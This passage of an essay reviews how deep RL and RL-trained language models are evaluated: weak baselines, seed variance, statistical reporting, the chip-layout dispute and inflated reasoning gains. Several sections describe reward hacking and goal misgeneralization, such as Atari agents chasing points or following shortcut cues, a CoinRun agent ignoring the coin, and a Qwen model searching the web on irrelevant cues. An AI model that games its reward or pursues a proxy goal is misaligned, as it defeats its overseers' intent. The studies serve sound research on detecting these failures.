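These are averages over ten seeds after a million steps. The oscillators matched or beat DDPG, an older deep RL algorithm, on every task except HalfCheetah. SAC scored roughly two to four and a half times as much as the oscillators on every task except Swimmer. Its advantage on those four tasks is therefore a real gain over a simple baseline, even though the comparison was designed to make that baseline look respectable.

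Oscillators can score 1,508 on Walker without sensing the robot's surroundings, so a score of that size is not evidence that a policy has learned to balance. The oscillators did have an advantage over the general algorithms, because their designers knew that walking is rhythmic and chose a range of frequencies for each robot.

Scores in simulation poorly predicted performance on a real robot. Raffin and colleagues trained both SAC and the oscillators in simulation to drive a cat-sized four-legged robot. SAC's policy walked at 0.81 metres per second in simulation but 0.04 on the real robot, where its rapid, jerky commands could have damaged the motors. The oscillators walked at 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 on the robot. But the team deliberately did not vary the simulated conditions during training, which is the usual remedy. In a separate test, noise on a single sensor sharply reduced SAC's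 score, and training with that noise largely solved the problem. The oscillators were immune to sensor noise but were affected by pushes, and they can't recover from a fall.

### An old Atari method with new settings

Comparisons with simple methods test whether a benchmark needs a complicated one. On Atari games, researchers instead found that an existing deep RL method could perform much better than earlier results suggested. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict what a game will show next and then practises on those predictions. It was meant to learn from only about 100,000 interactions with each real game, or two hours of play. The baseline was Rainbow, which learns from a stored record of its past play. Rainbow's designers had chosen its settings for 50 million interactions.

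SimPLe's developers tuned Rainbow by trying 12 combinations of settings with five runs each, but only on Pong and with up to a million interactions, ten times the number in the main comparison. With the winning combination, Rainbow collected 20,000 interactions before it started learning, then updated its network once every four interactions. In a test of 100,000 interactions, that allows only 20,000 updates.

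Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, let Rainbow start learning after 1,600 interactions and update after every interaction from then on, for about 98,000 updates. They also estimated the value of an action by looking 20 steps ahead instead of three. With these settings, Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score across 26 games after 70,000 interactions and was roughly 25% ahead at 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the games. Rainbow learned from 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe had used 15.2 million imagined ones.

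In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) independently tried a similar change, with eight updates per interaction. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, the median was 20.4% for this version of Rainbow, 10.2% for SimPLe and 2.3% for the Rainbow baseline in the SimPLe paper. Its training finished within a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

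Kielak concluded that the extra updates, not the learned model of the game, explained most of SimPLe's reported advantage. The comparison with the old baseline supports this, but whether Rainbow scored higher than SimPLe overall depends on the choice of average. Each method won 13 of the 26 games. In Kielak's results, Rainbow has the higher median score, but SimPLe has the higher mean, 37% against 29%, because it did extremely well on a few games such as Boxing and Crazy Climber.

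Learned models could still be useful despite the results of both studies. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that using a learned model to predict the next step from a situation the program has already seen can't be expected to teach it more than replaying what actually happened there. They expect a learned model to help more when the program uses it to plan ahead from its current situation, which replaying old experience doesn't allow.

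### Seeds, code versions and network size

Even when settings are chosen fairly, results can differ by chance. Henderson and colleagues trained the same TRPO program ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.0016. The example doesn't show how often this happens, since there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five and some splits will look much worse than others. But *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

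With five runs per method, two averages must differ by about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs to be significantly different at the 5% level in a standard test. With 20 runs each, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations is enough. Deep RL runs vary so much that even large differences can fall short of significance. In one comparison on the Walker task, the algorithm ACKTR averaged 2,285 and another, DDPG, averaged 1,582, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −81% to +112%.

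The choice of software mattered at least as much. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings. The original code scored 1,939, a second version 834, and a third 205. A researcher whose method scored 1,000 could have reported a nearly fivefold improvement or a loss, depending on which version was the baseline. Network size also had a large effect. PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. The larger network probably needed different values for other settings.

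Small programming choices can account for most of the difference in performance between two algorithms. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), which drew on more than 250,000 experiments of its own, cites an earlier finding that such choices explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. PPO was still the better program to use, but it was a mistake to credit the idea it is named after for an improvement that came mostly from the surrounding code.

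### Averages and intervals from a few runs

More runs would solve the problem of chance, but five runs on each of 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) therefore asked how to learn as much as possible from a few runs. They recommend reporting a different average, along with a measure of its uncertainty.

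The average is the interquartile mean, the mean of the middle half of the scores. Suppose a method plays two games four times each and scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 on the first and 50, 60, 70 and 80 on the second. Dropping the lowest two and the highest two of these eight scores leaves 30, 40, 50 and 60, whose mean is 45. If the best run had scored 800 instead of 80, the ordinary mean would rise from 45 to 135, but the interquartile mean would still be 45.

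The median also resists extreme scores, but it wastes information. Kielak's median for Rainbow over 26 games depends only on the two games in the middle, Kangaroo and James Bond. Applying the interquartile mean to Kielak's game averages gives 17.3% for Rainbow and 18.0% for SimPLe. That is practically a tie, which fits the 13 wins each far better than the median or the mean does. (Agarwal and colleagues pool the individual runs, which would be more accurate.)

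To estimate uncertainty, they use the bootstrap, which treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened. In the two-game example, a computer draws four scores at random from each game's four, and may draw the same score more than once. It might get 10, 20, 20 and 40 for the first game and 50, 60, 60 and 80 for the second. The middle four of these eight scores are 20, 40, 50 and 60, so the interquartile mean is 42.5. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval, here 35 to 55. This bootstrap is called stratified because it resamples each game separately, so every resample contains both games in equal proportion.

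With an estimate of 45 and an interval from 35 to 55, eight runs provide little evidence about whether this method beats one that scores 50. To compare two methods directly, researchers should compute an interval for the difference between them, since two methods can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap. The bootstrap can't make up for too few runs, and Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow with only three runs per game.

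They applied these tools to the same benchmark of 26 Atari games with 100,000 interactions each. For five methods, they trained 100 runs per game and then drew small samples of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. The published medians were well above or below what those methods score on average. Van Hasselt's version of Rainbow may be better than Kielak's, although the published figures suggested the opposite. The researchers also simulated improvements in one method. Using medians, they needed about 25 runs to show a 25% improvement and about 100 to show a 10% improvement. They needed fewer runs when they used the interquartile mean.

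Inconsistent scoring also distorted comparisons. The paper that introduced CURL reported the best score reached during training, while most others reported the score at the end. When van Hasselt's Rainbow was scored by CURL's rule, it came out far above CURL, so the published improvement over Rainbow was actually a decline. A newer method, SPR, did keep its lead over its rivals in the large study, although a sample of five runs would have overstated its median.

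### A few tasks standing for many

Statistics on the runs can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. In the tests by Henderson and colleagues, DDPG averaged 5,037 and TRPO 1,254 on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper DDPG averaged 1,632 and TRPO 2,965. Either algorithm could therefore have looked better in a paper that reported only one of these tasks.

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on cooperative multi-agent RL, in which several programs learn to work together. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and roughly 40% of those from 2021 had no ablation. Scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm, varied widely between papers on the same task, even with the same software version and training time.

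Many of these papers use battles from the video game StarCraft as their benchmark. It has 23 maps, but researchers haven't agreed which to use, so they can choose maps after seeing the results. To test how much this matters, Gorsane and colleagues took the original data for 14 maps, on which QMIX clearly beat an older algorithm called VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common kind of selection, QMIX's lead vanished and VDN appeared to learn from less experience. A selection that looks balanced can therefore hide a difference that is clear across all 14 maps, though the reanalysis doesn't show that any particular paper chose its maps after seeing the results.

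Even test cases chosen honestly may not represent the full range of conditions a method has to handle. A program for controlling traffic lights has to work at junctions of many shapes and with many levels of traffic, yet researchers usually test on only a few combinations. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Vindula Jayawardana and colleagues compared how methods ranked on a few chosen cases with how they ranked across the whole family of variations. The order often changed substantially, both for traffic lights and for standard control problems.

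Methods can also depend on details that nobody thought of as part of the task. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) studied methods that, like SimPLe, add imagined experience to real experience. These methods did well on the Gym robots, but their performance could drop sharply on similar robots in a DeepMind collection that uses the same physics simulator. Modern techniques meant to fix the methods' known weaknesses didn't help consistently. Averaging over more seeds on the six Gym robots would not have revealed this problem.

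### The dispute over chip layout

The most public argument about a deep RL baseline concerns chip design. Engineers have to place large components, such as blocks of memory, so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. In 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that a deep RL program could do this in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on measures including power use, speed and area. Google has since used the program, now called AlphaChip, to help design several generations of its AI chips.

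Critics argued that the paper had not compared the program with strong enough alternatives, and that outsiders couldn't check the results because the chip designs were secret. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. A commercial layout program and simulated annealing both generally did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old search method that makes random changes, keeps those that help, and occasionally accepts a harmful one to avoid getting stuck.

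Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the re-evaluation had skipped pre-training, in which the program is first trained on other chips, although learning from earlier designs was central to the method. They said it had also used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on designs that were not representative of modern chips.

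The critics say that Google's paper used weak baselines, and Google says that the critics ran a weak version of its method. Both complaints can be right. A version without pre-training is a poor test of the full system, and beating human engineers doesn't show that RL is better than simulated annealing with the same computing time. Google's use of the program in real chips is good evidence that its layouts are usable, but weaker evidence that they are better than other tools' layouts, because nobody outside the company can see what another tool would have produced for the same blocks.

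A convincing test would use recent chip designs that both sides can inspect, and would give each method an equal computing budget. Whoever runs it would also have to decide whether pre-training counts towards that budget. A company that designs many chips can pre-train once and reuse the result, much as a neural solver for fluids is trained once and used many times. For a laboratory with a single chip to lay out, pre-training may be most of the computation.

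### Has practice improved?

The review of multi-agent papers found some improvement by 2021, with more ablations and measures of uncertainty than in earlier years. The recommendations of Agarwal and colleagues have also spread. Raffin and colleagues, for instance, ran ten seeds per task and reported interquartile means with 95% intervals. A trend in one subfield and individual examples don't establish how the average deep RL paper has changed.

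Tuning has proved harder to reform than statistics, because a paper can report its final runs perfectly and leave out the tuning runs that came before them. This has happened in offline RL, where programs are supposed to learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment logs, without trying anything out. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson et al., 2025) reported that researchers often chose their settings by testing many candidate policies in the live environment, and often didn't document it. A hospital couldn't test dozens of candidate policies on patients to find the best learning rate.

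Their protocol includes the number of live trials in the result, so readers can see how well each method does with few trials and with many. They also rewrote existing algorithms in a common style so that differences in surrounding code would not be mistaken for differences in ideas. Under these conditions, two new algorithms of their own substantially outperformed the established ones.

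## Do trained agents learn the task or a shortcut through it?

An agent, meaning a program that acts in a game or some other environment, can beat strong baselines over many seeds and still have learned something other than the task. In the Atari game Pong, for example, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, a player scores when the other misses, and a complete win is 21 points to nil. Several deep RL methods win by 18 points or more. But the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle without looking at the ball.

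### Pong with a frozen opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered a shortcut in Pong by building an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen and computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the paddles. It then picks an action using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those relations. The tree for Pong compared the agent's own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. In a sample of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

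Nobody can read an ordinary network this way, so the researchers hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play. Networks trained on normal Pong dropped to the level of random play. But they had never seen a screen with only one paddle in training, and that alone might have confused them.

A better test in Pong is to freeze the opponent after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. Every object looks normal, and scoring should be easier because the opponent can be out of position, but its paddle no longer shows where the ball is. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on six deep RL methods in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15, and four of the others went from winning to losing by at least 13. The exception was IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies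 of a game at once, whose winning margin fell only from 9 points to 6. A version of PPO that saw the objects with the background masked out also kept winning, by 12 points instead of 18. Agents trained on Pong can therefore learn the shortcut, but not all of them come to depend on it.

Researchers had already applied importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect a decision, to Pong networks. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player. But they show only that a region matters, not how the network uses it. The opponent's paddle would be highlighted whether the network was aiming for the gap the opponent had left or using the paddle as a substitute for the ball. Distinguishing the two requires a test in which the paddle's position no longer predicts the ball's.

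Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their interpretable agent's list of objects and retrained it. The agent could then play both normal Pong and the version with a hidden opponent, so the hidden version is winnable. The fix was easy only because they already knew which object to remove.

### Easier versions of Atari games

An agent that fails on a harder version of a game may fail just because the game is harder, since people would do worse too. Difficulty is a much less likely explanation when the agent fails on a version that people find no harder than the original. Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 games, on this idea. Because the games' source code isn't public, they change values in the game's memory while it runs, which lets them stop traffic, remove enemies or recolour a player.

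To check that the changes make games easier, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. The analysis included 128 people according to the appendix, though the main text also gives 134. People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep RL methods that learn from the whole screen, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

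| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: player turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stop | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
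| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The PPO agent crossed 31 times in moving traffic but only 8 times when the cars had stopped. This is hard to explain if the agent had learned to avoid cars in general.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores show that the agents adapt badly, but not every drop has the same cause as the one in Pong. In Boxing, the agents may have failed to recognise a player in a new colour, since a version of PPO that saw objects as plain shapes scored 96 both before and after the change. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby, but punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that had learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch could no longer score once the monkeys were gone. The fault lay partly in the scoring,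 because the agent had learned to do what earned points.

Even the count of 10 games includes a doubtful case. The paper measures performance relative to random play, and its tables show that IMPALA clearly lost more than half its performance on nine games. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. It counts as a loss because random play scored higher on both versions and improved by more.

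The comparison with people has several problems. The participants always played the changed version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Having half of them play it first would have shown how much practice mattered. They could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents received no further training. An example screen in the appendix included a description of the change for the player ("All cars are stopped"). In Asterix, random play scored about nine times as many points on the changed version as on the original, so part of the fifteenfold human improvement came from more generous scoring.

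People did worse on the two remaining games. In Bank Heist, the change replaced two banks with police cars that chase the player, which may not make the game easier. People's scores fell by about a tenth, and every deep RL method tested scored zero. In Ms. Pac-Man, people lost about a third of their score in the new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired, or that they too had learned routes that didn't carry over. The agents lost more, between 64% and 95%, but that drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a failure on a game that people found easier.

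The title's claim about "human intelligence" goes well beyond the experiment. The paper defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks, and most of the methods tested date from 2015 to 2020. People already know that a boxer in red shorts is still a boxer, but each agent had trained on only one version of one game and had never seen anything to suggest that colour could change.

### Games an agent can play without looking

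Some benchmarks don't require an agent to react to what it sees. The original Atari consoles had no source of randomness, so in the usual research software each game began in the same state, and the same actions always produced the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) exploited this with a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of actions it has tried and the points they earned, then repeats the best sequence with an occasional random change to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

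Machado and colleagues' remedy is to give the game a 25% chance, at each time step, of ignoring the new command and repeating the agent's previous action. A recorded sequence with ten changes of action then has a 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% chance of running exactly as recorded. Unlike an agent that watches the screen, one that follows a recording can't correct for a late action. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, the first deep RL method to match human players on many Atari games.

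| Game | Brute, repeatable | Brute, random repeats | DQN, repeatable | DQN, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When the games were repeatable, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. When actions were randomly repeated, it lost on all five games, while DQN's scores hardly changed. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for deep RL, reports that random action repeats usually lower scores but that Rainbow still outscores DQN.

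Other forms of randomness work less well. If only the starting position varies, the rest of the game is still repeatable, and programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can be too harsh. In the game Q*bert, one wrong jump can send the character off the pyramid, whereas with random repeats the agent has a chance to cancel a move before the character reaches the edge.

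The StarCraft battles that researchers use to compare cooperative methods such as QMIX had a similar weakness. *SMACv2* (2022) showed that policies given only the number of elapsed time steps can sometimes win in several scenarios. These policies receive no information about the enemy's position or their teammates' actions, so a win in those scenarios is poor evidence of cooperation. Similarly, the oscillators that made simulated robots walk used no sensor readings. The paper introduced a new version of the StarCraft benchmark in which the battles vary.

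Randomly repeating actions stops memorised sequences from working, but agents can still use other shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues set a 25% chance of repeating the previous action in both training and testing, and most of their agents still depended on the opponent's paddle in Pong. The repeats delay the agent's own movements, but the opponent still follows the ball, so its paddle still indicates where the ball is.

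### Keeping the skill and pursuing the wrong target

Most of the Pong agents lost their ability to play when the shortcut stopped working. In other cases, an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The standard example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when Langosco and co-workers (2022) moved the coin, the trained agents avoided it and ran to the end.

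CoinRun correctly rewarded agents for reaching the coin. The training levels had different layouts, which prevented agents from memorising a route, but the coin was always at the end. During training, an agent that learned to reach the end of the level therefore earned the same reward as one that learned to reach the coin.

Kangaroo has a different problem, because punching monkeys did earn more reward than climbing. Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for moving towards the baby, and their readable agent then completed the level every time. Such corrections can introduce new faults. In Skiing, the researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags, so they had to add another reward for speed.

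An experiment with simulated houses shows goal misgeneralization in a task closer to practical use. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) trained an agent to find household objects using camera images. In the 20 training houses, all kitchens had red walls, all bedrooms green and all living rooms blue. The test houses had new layouts, so the agent couldn't have memorised where things were. When the researchers also swapped the wall colours, the agent's success rate dropped by 69%. It could still find its way around a house, but it searched by wall colour instead of room type, so when sent to find a sofa, it would look in a bedroom with blue walls.

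Their remedy uses CLIP, a network that turns pictures and descriptions into comparable lists of numbers. During training, they took the numbers for the agent's current view and added a multiple of the difference between the numbers for "red wall" and "blue wall", or another pair of colours. This imitates repainting the walls without altering the simulator. With this method, the drop was 23%. As with the repair to Pong, the researchers had to know the misleading cue beforehand, and in this case they had introduced it themselves.

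### Language agents that search when they see a cue

Language models that use tools can learn shortcuts for deciding when to use them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a reference number from a web index. They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the cue and measured how often it searched the web.

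| Cue added to factual questions in training | Harder mathematics: search rate without → with cue | Grade-school mathematics: without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

The model could tell a factual question from a mathematics problem without the cue. But its reward depended only on the final answer, so it wasn't penalized for an unnecessary search if the answer was still right. This behaviour may not show up in an ordinary accuracy test. On grade-school problems, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy more, by 11.8 points.

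In other runs, the researchers added cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems, but this did not produce a comparable rise in unnecessary Python use. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how well the model had learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed, so it had little successful tool use to associate with a cue. The cue's meaning also seems to matter, because when the researchers put the programming cues on factual questions instead, the search rate on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. However, with only two tools and two kinds of question, the experiment can't separate the effect of competence from the effects of other differences between web search and Python.

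The researchers also varied how often the instruction about tags appeared with factual questions in training. When 80% of the training examples with this cue were factual, the cue raised the search rate on the harder mathematics problems by 11.7 points. At 70% it had no effect, and at 50% it raised the rate by 2.1 points. The shortcut therefore largely vanished below 80%. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers tested only one cue this way and trained the model once at each level, for 30 steps.

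Changing the reward removed the shortcut. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent's reward became

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls.

A right answer with one unnecessary search then earns 0.5 instead of 1, and with three it earns −0.5, less than a wrong answer without tools. Under this reward, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without the cue, and its overall accuracy on them did not fall. But the paper's tables give results for this version only on mathematics, where web search is unnecessary, so a model that never searched would do just as well. Ruling that out would require showing that the model still searches when a factual question requires it.

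## Did reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning repeat these errors?

Reinforcement learning can also train a language model to solve mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each solution's reward with those of the other solutions to the same problem. If two of eight solutions are correct, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

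After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many groups applied RL to small open models and reported large gains. The baseline in these papers is usually the same model before the extra training. The starting model's score depends heavily on how researchers test it, which can make the comparison unfair.

### Why a starting model can score too low

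A base model has learned only to continue text. It may solve a problem but put the answer where the scoring program doesn't check, or reach its length limit before it gets to an answer. The prompt also affects its score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that formatting can substantially change the starting score of Qwen-Math, a family of models that many of these papers use. RL trains a model under one prompt, one answer format and one length limit, so the model learns to work within them. The starting model hasn't been trained for these settings, so it is effectively an untuned baseline.

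*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the effect of answer format by scoring the same outputs with different programs. On one question, a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters wrote that the correct answer was B, while its RL-trained successor put the letter B in a box, a common way to mark a final answer in mathematics. A program that reads only boxed answers marked the first wrong and the second right. Over 500 science questions, the measured accuracy gain from RL was 30.6 points with this program, 9.8 with one that reads answers in either form, and 1.0 with a third that recognises more ways of stating an answer.

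Lyu repeated this for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of it came from a change of format. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models the share was only 2%, because the larger starting model already boxed its answers when asked. Format also mattered little on two mathematics tests where both models boxed almost every answer. Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts, so the 82% doesn't measure the error in any published result.

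### Ten runs of a 30-question test

Many of the reported gains were on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American competition for strong secondary-school students, where one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine released models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that the same model's score could vary by up to 15 points. A new seed here meant only asking a finished model the same questions again, whereas in classical deep RL it usually meant training a new agent. Luck in training would therefore add to this variation. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the test on different computers moved them by up to 8.

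They then retested published models on the same software and hardware, with suitable prompts and settings tuned for each model. They averaged ten runs on each AIME test and three on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start: R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
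| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| **Start: Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| **Start: Qwen2.5, 7 billion** | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
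| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |

The first starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and most RL methods added little to it. Open-RS3's developers had reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 (14 of 30 questions), but in the retest it scored only a point above the starting model. A second group measured its score at 30.9% (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). The developers' reported score is 3.7 standard deviations above the average in the first retest, so one lucky run is unlikely to fully explain it.

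Hochlehnert and colleagues also present a chart in which all the gains on this starting model fall within the range of its individual runs. That comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain it. DeepScaleR also gained 8.0 points on AIME 2025, which has different questions. Open-RS2's lead of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error of 2.9 points.

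RL on base models produced clearer gains. Three methods, including Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 by 12 to 15 points. On five of six tests, Open-Reasoner-Zero also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, which had learned from examples how to answer questions. Some gains were limited to particular tests. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Open-Reasoner-Zero gained about 16 points on both.

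In the retest, supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, produced more consistent gains. But several of the models trained this way imitated solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned to reason through RL, so their gains don't show that RL was unnecessary.

Tu and colleagues add that papers often allow the trained model more attempts than the starting model. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five, so a difference in attempts alone can look like a large gain. When they re-ran the evaluations behind 14 published scores of RL-trained models under common conditions, eight scores came out lower than reported and six higher. On average, the published scores were 2.2 points higher than the new ones. They re-ran only the trained models in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much the gains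 were overstated.

### Did the model start at 49% or 64%?

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay on seven widely shared papers. They compared the scores these papers reported for models before reinforcement learning with scores for the same models from Qwen's own releases or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low, and in several the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than the starting model did in those other evaluations. Better prompts, sampling settings and methods of extracting answers could have produced the same improvement without training.

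One of the seven papers reported that RL helps even when the rewards are random. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion parameters, scored about 49% on MATH-500 and gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 28.8 from correct ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same starting model, and two other papers also found about 64%. With 64.3% as the baseline, the trained scores of about 70% and 78% are gains of only 6 and 13.5 points, so the gain from random rewards is less than half the gain from correct ones, rather than three quarters.

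This subtraction mixes two test set-ups. In online discussion of the essay, a reader objected that a better set-up might raise the trained model's score as well. If it would raise that score by x points, then

gain from random rewards = 6 + x.

If x = 0, most of the reported gain disappears. If x = 15, the trained model benefits as much as the starting model did, and the full 21-point gain remains. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that it would be better to retest every model under one set-up, but replied that nobody else could do so because, as far as they knew, the trained models' weights had not been released. They asked researchers to publish each model's individual answers in future. They also argued that if better test settings can raise the score this much, a higher score isn't good evidence of better reasoning.

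The three methods that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested on this starting model used correct rewards and gained 12 to 15 points. This is close to the 13.5 points that the subtraction gives for correct rewards, which suggests that x was small, although the training methods differed. The reader concluded that the papers had provided too little evidence for their claims, which is a weaker criticism than saying the claims were false.

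### How could random rewards help at all?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, compared different rewards on several kinds of task. In one condition they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the right format. These are their results for the general Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Format rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
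| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| SynLogic (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| KOR-Bench, Operation section | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |

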